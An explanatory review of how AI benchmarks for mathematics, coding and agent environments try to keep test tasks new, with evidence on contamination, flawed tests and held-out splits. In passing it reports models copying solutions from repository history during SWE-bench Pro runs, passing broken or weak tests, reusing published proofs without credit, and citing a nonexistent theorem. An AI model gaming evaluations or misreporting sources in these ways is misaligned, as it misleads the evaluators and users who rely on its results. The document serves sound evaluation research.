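The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6, with no output on a seventh | $3,186 |
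| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil is a harness that mainly calls GPT-5.5 Pro. It produced nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, but the organisers think it would plausibly have passed, since GPT-5.5 Pro did. This is one reason to give its result as six or seven passes. Another is that some proofs were close to the line between minor and major revisions, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, which puts ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at four to five. With only ten problems, the 95% Wilson interval for six passes runs from 31% to 83%, so the test can't establish that the harness is better than the model it uses.

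Even when a problem's proof is kept secret, the method behind it may already be published. Richard Schwartz based one problem on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025, changing the setting so that his published results would not apply directly. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof, and some copied its labels without credit. ProofCouncil, however, solved a problem about random differential equations with an argument that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported proof relied on a theorem that does not exist.

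Evaluators can use a secret problem only once if they then publish it, as the First Proof team did in June 2026. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, keeps most of its problems private and requires exact answers that a program can check. The problems can therefore be reused, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* that Epoch reviewed the problems with AI help, revised 135 of 350 and removed another 12, so 42% had contained errors. Scores from before the correction are hard to interpret, because a model could have lost credit for a right answer. Balunovic and colleagues add that private benchmarks are unfair if their owners give some companies access.

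Scores on FrontierMath have since risen very high. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, by the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026), reports that the best result on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems with known answers, was about 10% in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable had reached about 90%, and OpenAI's most recent models were slightly higher. He concludes that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. That goes further than the evidence, because these problems all have numerical answers that their authors already knew, while much research consists of finding proofs.

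Stump and colleagues also found errors in their own collection of 100 research-level questions. An AI review led them to revise 12 questions and remove three. Later comparisons with models' answers led them to correct four reference answers, three of which now match GPT-5.5 Pro's. Such comparisons improve a test, but they are more likely to reveal an error when a model disagrees with the reference answer than when both give the same wrong answer.

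Their selection of questions may also have lowered GPT-5.5's starting score. They accepted a question only if at most three of five models solved it, so a question was more likely to be accepted if a model happened to miss it. GPT-5.5 got 44 questions right in that single attempt, but averaged 52% when an outside company ran it 20 times on each question. Part of the difference may be bad luck in the first attempt. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions. It had web search and could run code, unlike GPT-5.5 in the first attempt, so the increase does not come only from a better model. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 90 questions when it could run code and 68 when it could not.

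### Open problems

If no one has solved a problem, its solution can't have been in any model's training data. Open problems therefore avoid the main weakness of competition mathematics, if they really are open. The First Proof candidate that followed quickly from an existing paper shows that even specialists can miss a relevant result.

Even when a problem is new, the methods that solve it may be familiar. Yang-Hui He describes how an AI system refuted the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, by using techniques from algebraic number theory that combinatorics specialists did not normally use. The solution was new, but the system had probably encountered the techniques in its training data. This is a reason to describe the test precisely, but it does not make the result less impressive, since much human research also consists of finding new uses for known techniques.

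A success rate is meaningful only if someone fixes the list of problems in advance. Epoch did this in 2026 with a set of open problems, which the proposers and referees graded by importance before any were solved. He reports that 10 of 49 had fallen by the autumn:

| Grade | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

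AI systems solved five of the ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. The overall figure of 20% counts both kinds of solution and pools the efforts of everyone who tried, with no limit on attempts, so it is not the success rate of any one agent.

A much larger release is harder to interpret. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that on October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The 372 problems are about 9.3% of those tried, but this does not mean that the model can solve 9.3% of open problems.

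The success rate counts partial progress as well as full solutions, and it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Some problems stay open for decades despite serious effort, while others stay open because hardly anyone has tried them. A model that solves 30% of neglected problems and 2% of famous ones would score 9.3% on a list that is about one quarter neglected problems and 16% on a list that is half neglected.

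The failures are also hard to interpret. A model may fail to prove an open conjecture because the conjecture is false, because current methods cannot settle it, or because the problem is beyond that model. An AIME problem, by contrast, is known to have a solution that some students found. To measure what training contributed, researchers would also need to run an earlier version of the model on the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompts and without access to the new manuscripts. The solved problems can no longer be used to test any later model that reads those manuscripts.

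## How are coding tasks kept new?

Most coding tests use tasks that programmers have already solved, often in public, so an agent may have seen the task, the solution or the surrounding code in training. To keep tasks new, evaluators can change the problem, the repository (a project's code and change history), the programming language or the kind of task.

| What is new | Example | What stays familiar |
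|---|---|---|
| Problem | A contest problem published last week | Language, format and common algorithms |
| Repository | A bug in a little-known project | Language, tools and kind of job |
| Language | Sorting a list in Brainfuck, which has eight one-character commands | The problem and its algorithm |
| Kind of job | Reorganising code without changing what it does | Language, and often the repository |

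LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems described earlier, changes only the problem. It records when each problem was published, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its cutoff date, when its training data ends. As with mathematics contests, this protection ends once developers train a model on later data, so a LiveCodeBench score is hard to interpret without the publication dates of the problems it covers.

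### How repository tests are scored

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether agents can repair real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects, with 850 from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each task pairs an issue, usually a bug report, with the changes that programmers made to resolve it. The agent receives the issue and the code from before those changes, and edits the code. The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen.

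*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. An agent solves the task only if every test passes.

In one Django task, the program wrongly accepts usernames that end in a line break. A fail-to-pass test could check that the program rejects "alice" followed by a line break, and a pass-to-pass test could check that it still accepts plain "alice". An agent that made the program reject every username would pass the first test and fail the second.

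In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench-Live, tasks have a median of 1,865 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so a single test is often the only check that the agent has fixed the bug.

### Fresh issues

SWE-bench-Live has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same harness on this set and on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked. The model solved 43.20% of the Verified tasks and 19.25% of the newer ones.

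Unfamiliar repositories explain little of that difference. The agent solved 22.96% of new issues from eight of the original SWE-bench repositories and 18.89% of issues from the other repositories. The first group had 216 tasks, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance. The agent's success rate also showed no clear trend with issue date, although many issues were older than the model. The remaining explanations are that the model knew the Verified tasks unusually well, or that the new tasks were harder or less fair. Engineers had removed unclear tasks from Verified, whereas a program selected the tasks in SWE-bench-Live.

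*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) collects new tasks continuously, runs every model five times in one simple harness, and marks results that include issues older than the model. Its comparison of two versions of DeepSeek-V3 comes close to measuring transfer. The December 2024 version scored 35.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and the March 2025 version scored 39.7%. On fresh tasks from March and April 2025, the older version scored 21.9% and the newer one 21.3%. The newer version showed no improvement on these tasks, though variation between runs could hide a gain of almost 3 points.

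Automatic collection lowers task quality. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a task's tests were fair, and it agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched them 56% of the time.

Scores on fresh tasks have since risen. For January 2026, the news site AI-Radar reports a best score of 52.9%, from Claude Code with Opus 4.6. That month's set had only 48 tasks, which gives a standard error of up to 7 points. The best score for February was 65.3%, according to the website AI Productivity, but the organisers had removed an 80-step limit and the prompt's worked demonstrations. The two months therefore differ in both tasks and harness.

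### Familiar repositories in disguise

Another approach keeps the bug and changes how the code around it looks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. After the renaming, an agent would see Django's QuerySet as LedgerSuite. The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the bug remained and the tests that had passed before still passed.

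On Verified, these changes lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 46.8% to 35.6% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, while rewording the issue had almost none. In one Django task, the agent reached the same fix but took 217 actions instead of 37. Across tasks, more than 80% of the additional actions were spent finding the relevant code.

Renaming could also make code harder for someone who had never seen it, because a good name explains what a function does. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This supports their view that the agents had relied on familiarity, but the control is weak because the model solved only 19 of these tasks before the changes. A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks,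 which random variation could have offset.

### Rare and new languages

A coding task can be made new by changing the programming language while keeping the problem the same. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and tested models on them in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, while Shakespeare programs look like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in the esoteric languages, even with the documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running the program.

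In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave agents the same problems in four of the languages, along with a folder for their files and unlimited test runs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The "limited feedback" column shows GPT-5.4's best result in the earlier study.

| Language | Public repositories on GitHub | GPT-5.4, limited feedback | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
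|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 5.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 31.3 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 |

Sharma and Chopra use the number of public repositories in a language to estimate how much of it was in the training data, which is unknown. Python has 684,596 repositories, and all four languages are rare by comparison. But rarity does not explain the order of the scores. With limited feedback, GPT-5.4 scored higher in Befunge-98 and Shakespeare than in Whitespace, which has more repositories than either.

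GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often avoided writing the unfamiliar language by hand. On one problem, Opus's handwritten 1,884-byte Brainfuck program failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. When the researchers banned such generators, Opus fell from 64 to 27 solved Brainfuck problems out of 80, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Turning much of an unfamiliar task into Python programming is a useful way to handle something new, but it makes the score depend heavily on Python skill.

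Written advice to use generators did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. It solved 64 when given a library of Python helper functions that contained no solutions, so it apparently struggled to build a generator rather than to think of using one. Mainstream tests barely separate the six agents in the study, which all scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Five of the six were within about 3 points of each other on LiveCodeBench v6.

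Esoteric languages are rare and intentionally difficult, so a low score could come from either property. Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024, is a more realistic case. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3.23% unaided and 63.23% when it could search the documentation and run code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 45.16% to 81.94%. Claude's high starting score suggests that it had already seen some Cangjie or could infer much of it from similar languages. The problems were old and public, so the test measures how well a model expresses known solutions in a new language.

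Whether a model seems to know a programming language can depend on the test. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, the models wrote no valid programs on two test sets, but the best model completed 46.9% of the 32 self-contained tasks in a third.

### New kinds of job

Repository tests now also cover more than bug reports. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists benchmarks for adding features and for issues that include images. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) adds performance improvements and refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). One refactoring set, SWE-Bench ProMax, has 170 tasks in seven languages, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026).

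Refactoring also needs different scoring. If the program already behaves correctly, an agent that changed nothing would pass every behavioural test, so the scorer needs another way to check that the code is better organised.

Coding test tasks often differ from the training tasks in several ways at once. The official SWE-bench site lists a multilingual set of 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages. An agent trained only on the Python tasks would face new repositories and new languages, though a language missing from those tasks can still be common in pretraining data.

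### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 went into the new set. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

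- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One tested for a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked additional features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were hard for o3 and so more likely to be flawed. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of Verified, but OpenAI did not audit the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", cites Epoch's earlier estimate of 5–10%.

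OpenAI also investigated whether models remembered the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three models over as many as 15 turns, varying its approach each time. All three recalled details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix from a short piece of the issue, including the exact new condition.
- Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, quoted a comment in the changed code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of an issue and its fix from the task's identification number alone.

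GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI did not report what share of tasks each model recalled. Chen and colleagues tested a different group of models by revealing each issue gradually. They found signs of recall for more than 65% of Verified tasks, and recall of the fix or the tests for more than 18%.

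A Django task shows how such memory can raise a score. The hidden tests require a parameter named edit_only, but this name is not specified in the issue, so an agent could write a working solution with a different parameter name and fail. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added edit_only around version 4.1 and that the code was from a development version of 4.1, so it should add the parameter.

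GPT-5.2 could have learned the name from Django's release notes without remembering the fix. Removing every SWE-bench task from the training data would still leave those notes in. Knowing the name is legitimate in ordinary Django work, but this task uses the code as it was before the change, so here the knowledge came from a later date.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Scores then rose much higher, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a best result of 97.00% on September 1, 2026, by Claude Opus 5. That is 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the agent must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed. Some of these may have required only a lucky or sensible guess, but it is very unlikely that all of them did.

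### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private repositories. OpenAI had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results after mid-June 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher classified 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

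Some tests were again too strict, and some instructions left out requirements or were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. The audit also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

The best agent's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the agent must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main flaw in about 69 tasks, so it passed at least 36 tasks with other flaws. On those tasks, the agent may have remembered something, guessed well, or found the answer during the test.

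The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the repository's history. After the company replaced it with DeepSWE, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's coding index rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Evaluators can prevent this kind of copying. Epoch AI, for example, blocks network access and deletes all history from after the issue when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

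### How flawed tests distort transfer

Flawed tests can make an agent appear to generalise worse or better than it does. Let s be the share of tasks the agent can really solve, r the share of tasks whose tests reject every correct solution, and a the share whose tests accept anything. If the flaws are unrelated to difficulty, the expected score is

score = s · (1 − r − a) + a

Suppose an agent can solve 60% of tasks in both familiar and fresh repositories. If overly strict tests reject correct solutions to 5% of the familiar tasks and 30% of the fresh ones, it scores 57% and 42%. The agent is equally capable in both, but the 15-point drop looks like poor generalisation. If instead the tests for 20% of the fresh tasks accept any solution and none are too strict, it scores 68% on the fresh tasks and appears to do better on new work.

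Comparing the same agent before and after training on the same tasks removes only some of this distortion. With 30% of tasks spoiled, a real improvement from 40% to 60% raises the measured score from 28% to 42%. If training instead taught the agent no new skill but exposed it to release notes that let it pass half of the spoiled tasks, its score would rise from 28% to 43%, almost the same gain.

Weak tests are hard to notice because people rarely question a passing result. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the scorer runs only the test files that programmers changed along with the original fix, and these may not cover everything an agent's changes affect. In one case, agents had to stop the mathematics library SymPy from raising an error when it shouldn't. Some fixes passed the tests even though they also removed the error in cases where it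 was needed.

### Private code and private tests

After the first audit, OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks. Private repositories keep the code, its history and its release notes off the public web, so a model is unlikely to have learned a name like edit_only in advance. Evaluators can also write new tasks and tests. Programmers usually write a repository's tests to check one particular change, but evaluators can write tests that accept any working solution. In GDPVal, another OpenAI benchmark, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Reviewers can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form, but this approach is expensive.

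Keeping coding tasks private doesn't make their tests fair. Anyone can read the public SWE-bench tasks and see when a test requires a function or a second space that the task description doesn't mention. With a private set, as with the FrontierMath benchmark described earlier, outsiders can't look for such errors or check whether the owner gave some developers access. They also can't tell how closely the code resembles public projects. Running a commercial model on the tasks sends them to its developer, so secrecy also depends on what data that company keeps.

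A benchmark owner could publish a random sample of tasks and keep the rest private. If outsiders found flaws in 15 of 50 published tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of flawed tasks in the whole set would run from about 19% to 44%. The sample would also help detect contamination later, because a model that had trained on the published tasks would probably do better on them than on the private ones.

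## What do splits of interactive environments hold out?

An environment such as ALFWorld is a program, so its developers can generate new tasks. Deciding how much of a task to keep out of training is harder. A split can hold out only the layout of a room, a whole type of chore, or everything about how an environment works, and researchers call all three "unseen".

### The official splits

In one ALFWorld task, the agent starts in a bathroom with a toilet, a sink, two countertops and four drawers, and has to find a candle, open a drawer and put the candle inside. ALFWorld's "unseen" split, the new-rooms test described earlier, has 134 tasks, while its "seen" split reuses training rooms with the objects in different places. Training covers all six task types, so an agent tested on the candle task has already put other objects away in other rooms.

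ScienceWorld's official split holds out variations of its 30 tasks, all of which appear in both training and testing. In one task, the agent must measure the temperature of an unknown substance in the bedroom, then put the substance in a yellow box in the living room if it is above 0°C or a purple box if it is below. Variations change details such as the substance or its location. One task about life stages has about ten variations, and one about friction has more than 1,300. Across all tasks, the split assigns 3,589 variations to training and 1,819 to testing.

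The new rooms in ALFWorld seem to make little difference to trained agents. In *PGPO*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the seen split as in-distribution and the unseen split as out-of-distribution. They fine-tuned four models on expert demonstrations, and three of them scored higher in the unseen rooms. Llama-2-7B, for example, scored 60.0% in seen rooms and 67.2% in unseen ones. Only Mistral-7B did worse in unseen rooms, scoring 68.7% compared with 72.1% in seen ones. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a general drop. The agents needed about one more turn per task in the unseen rooms, probably because they had to search more.

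*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* makes the same point with a stronger agent. After standard fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model solved 94.1% of the unseen split, compared with 89.6% for the hand-written expert program.

### Different meanings of "unseen"

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, test agents on 360 "seen" and 165 "unseen" ScienceWorld tasks. The seen set consists of tasks, or variations of tasks, that the agent learned from in training. The unseen set can involve new combinations of objects, new layouts or entirely new scientific concepts. These differ greatly in novelty, and a single score for the unseen set can't show how well agents handle each one.

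The distinction affects how to read their main result. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a Llama-2-7B agent's internal activity whether each step was leading to success. In the layers and steps they report, accuracy was 83–100% on seen tasks and, apart from one result of 50%, 73–100% on unseen tasks. They conclude that the model has an internal notion of success that also works out of distribution. This claim is modest if most of the unseen tasks rearrange familiar objects, but much stronger if many involve new concepts.

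Other researchers reserve "unseen" for whole environments, as Liu and colleagues do when they train an agent in Sokoban and test it in ScienceWorld.

### Holding out whole task types

Because the official test splits are so close to the training data, *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* divides the tasks by type instead. It uses "easy" types for training and keeps "hard" types for testing only. In ALFWorld, the easy types are placing an object, cleaning one before placing it, and examining one under a lamp. The hard types are heating an object, cooling one, and placing two objects. In ScienceWorld, the 17 easy tasks include boiling, using a thermometer and finding living things, while the 13 hard ones include building circuits, mixing chemicals and growing plants.

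The ScienceWorld split changes the tasks more than the ALFWorld split does. In ALFWorld, placing two objects largely means placing one object twice, and heating an object follows the same pattern as cleaning one, with a microwave instead of a sink. In ScienceWorld, the training tasks include no electricity, chemistry or genetics.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on successful expert demonstrations of the easy tasks. They then tested the models on 73 easy and 61 hard tasks from ALFWorld's unseen split, and on 85 easy and 64 hard tasks from ScienceWorld's test split. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column gives the results for a method that also supplies examples of the hard tasks during the test.

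| Model | Environment | Easy, untrained | Easy, fine-tuned | Hard, untrained | Hard, fine-tuned | Hard, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | ALFWorld | 8.2 | 98.6 | 0 | 34.4 | 88.5 |
| Ministral 3-8B | ScienceWorld | 14.4 | 38.8 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | ALFWorld | 1.4 | 61.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B | ScienceWorld | 0 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 35.6 | 86.3 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 90.2 |
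| Qwen 2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 1.2 | 24.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | ALFWorld | 6.8 | 98.6 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | ScienceWorld | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 29.7 |

All four fine-tuned models did much worse on ALFWorld's hard tasks than on its easy ones. The researchers call this a collapse and suggest that fine-tuning specialised the models too narrowly. That description fits Ministral poorly, because it scored zero before fine-tuning, and training on three types of chore taught it enough to complete 21 of 61 tasks of other types.

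The standard Qwen model fits the researchers' description better. After fine-tuning, its success rate on easy ALFWorld tasks rose by about 50 points, but the number of hard tasks it solved fell from 14 to 13. Its starting score was high, whereas the 1M version, a variant of the same model adapted to long inputs, started at only 3.3%. The researchers suspect that the standard model had already trained on ALFWorld tasks or close variants, but they could not check.

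### Newness and difficulty

ALFWorld's hard tasks are both new and more difficult than the easy training tasks. The expert program completed 97.5% of the easy training tasks and 62.2% of the hard ones, and every untrained model in the table did better on the easy tasks.

Difficulty probably explains only a small part of the drop, though. The Qwen model that solved 94.1% of the official unseen split had trained on all six task types, and it failed about eight of 134 tasks. Even if all eight failures were on the hard types, it solved about 87% of the tasks of those types. The same model solved 21.3% of them when its training left those types out. It also had fewer demonstrations to learn from in that case, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

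The "hard" tasks in ScienceWorld may not be harder than the easy ones. The expert program completed 99.0% of the hard training tasks and 93.7% of the easy ones. Before fine-tuning, Gemma and the standard Qwen model also did slightly better on the hard tasks, though the difference was only a few tasks. The lower scores on hard tasks after fine-tuning are therefore more likely due to the missing topics than to difficulty.

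The test sets are too small for precise estimates. With 61 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for Ministral's 34.4% runs from 24% to 47%. The tasks cover only three types, which adds to the uncertainty.

The scores also depend on the length of training. In trial runs with a Llama model, success on the hard tasks often kept rising well after the tenth pass through the demonstrations, even as the model got worse at predicting the expert's actions in validation examples. The main ALFWorld experiments stopped after ten passes, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

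### Examples of the held-out tasks

The method in the last column of the table gives the agent a store of recorded episodes. When a task begins, the harness finds the two episodes whose task descriptions are most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt. The method also fine-tunes the model with such episodes in its prompt, so that it learns to use them.

For the hard ALFWorld tasks, the store held records of 1,805 expert attempts at heating, cooling and placing two objects. An agent asked to heat an egg could therefore read how the expert had heated something else. Ministral solved 47.5% of the hard tasks with these records and no fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned model solved 34.4% without them. Adding the records raised the fine-tuned model's score to 67.2%, and training the model to use records raised it to 88.5%.

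That 88.5% measures how well the agent adapts to a new type of task after seeing examples. This ability is useful because an employer could often supply a few demonstrations of a new job. But the score does not measure how well the agent handles types that are new to it, because its memory is part of the reference data, as explained earlier.

The researchers reran the test three times with different stores to see how much the agent relied on the examples. The table gives Ministral's success rates on hard tasks, in percent, after training with records.

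| Records available during the test | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of expert attempts at hard tasks | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| Five expert attempts per hard type | 83.6 | 54.7 |
| Expert attempts at easy tasks only | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| The untrained model's own first attempts | 60.7 | 4.7 |
| None | 30.6 | 3.1 |

Without records, the Ministral agent did no better in ALFWorld than the ordinary fine-tuned model, which scored 31.1%. In ScienceWorld it did much worse, with 3.1% against 14.6%. Learning to use examples therefore did not help Ministral on new task types when it had none. By contrast, the two Qwen models with an empty store scored 34.4% and 36.1% on ALFWorld's hard tasks, about 13 points above their ordinary fine-tuned versions.

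A few examples were nearly as useful as the full set. With fifteen records, five for each hard type, the model scored 83.6% in ALFWorld. Its own first attempts doubled its score there, even though all 61 had failed. A failed attempt can show where objects are in the room, so part of this gain may come from knowing the particular task better. In ScienceWorld, the first attempts barely helped. Only two of the 64 had succeeded, and 29 had ended with the lowest possible score.

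Some tests let the agent build up its store as it goes. In Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues' *Evo-Memory* (2025), agents work through streams of tasks from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and other sets. After each task t, the simplest retrieval method updates the memory M by adding the task x, the agent's output ŷ and feedback f on whether it succeeded:

M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {(x_t, ŷ_t, f_t)}

As noted earlier, this makes later tasks less new than the first, so an average over the stream mixes performance with and without examples.

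### Lists of valid actions and other hints

The harness can also reduce how much of a test task is new to the agent. Some harnesses, including the one for the egg-heating agent described earlier, list every command that would work at each step. Suppose an agent that has never trained on cooling is holding an egg at the fridge. If the list includes "cool egg 1 with fridge 1", the agent only has to recognise the right option. Without the list, it has to know that cooling is possible here and write the command correctly.

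Two papers can use the same ALFWorld split but test different abilities, depending on what they tell the agent about the available commands. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* gives the agent only general templates, such as "go to (receptacle)", which stay the same throughout the episode. In early tests of untrained models, this stricter setup lowered performance by about 15%. The templates still show which kinds of command exist, so the agent does not have to discover the rules for itself.

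Some ScienceWorld tasks cannot be finished in 50 steps, so the evaluation allowed 120 for boiling and 150 for genetics. Under a uniform limit of 50, an agent would fail the longest tasks however well it understood them, and an evaluator could mistake this for poor generalisation.

The layout of the prompt can change a model's score greatly. With four retrieved records in a structured chat format, the untrained Qwen model solved 83.6% of ALFWorld's official unseen tasks, but with the records as plain text it solved only 1.5%. Ministral's score fell less, from 64.2% to 48.5%. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore come from a format that suits one model badly, so a fair comparison would try more than one format.

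### New apps

AppWorld simulates everyday apps that an agent operates by calling their functions. Its Test-Normal split contains new tasks. Each task in the harder Test-Challenge split also requires at least one app that no training task uses, so the agent has to learn some functions from the documentation.

Most of what an agent learns about particular apps is useful on Test-Normal. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) extracted written guidelines from an agent's attempts at the training and development tasks. Giving these to a GPT-4.1 agent raised its success on Test-Normal tasks from 69.6% to 73.2%. AppWorld groups related tasks into scenarios, and the share in which the agent solved every task rose from 50.0% to 64.3%.

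These percentages correspond to 117 and 123 of 168 tasks, and 28 and 36 of 56 scenarios. The agent had a net gain of only six tasks, but completing eight more scenarios required solving at least eight tasks it had failed before, so it must also have failed at least two that it used to solve. The net gain in tasks could be due to chance, though the gain in complete scenarios is harder to attribute to chance. Neither result shows whether the guidelines would help with an app they do not cover, which Test-Challenge could measure.

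A benchmark can also use apps that developers are less likely to have trained agents on. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi et al., June 2026) introduces GauntletBench, which has 20 tasks in each of five web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent tested completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expert training completed more than 80%.

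The human result shows that the tasks are feasible, but not why agents fail. The researchers chose tasks that depend heavily on vision, including following events over time and reasoning about 3D space. An agent that can't judge depth in an image would fail in the 3D modeller even if it had trained there. To separate weak vision from unfamiliarity with the application, evaluators could set equally demanding visual tasks in familiar applications. The 19.1% figure predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it may understate what agents can do now.

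### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games described by Chollet (2026), removes most of what an agent could know in advance. The games use no language and come with no instructions, so an agent has to try actions, work out the rules and goal from what happens, and then plan a solution. The designers intended the games to require only basic ideas, such as that of an object, and tested the games on people to adjust the difficulty. Human testers could solve every environment, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

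ARC-AGI-3 has 135 environments, split into public, semi-private and fully private sets, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* (2026). The post reports scores on the semi-private set of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

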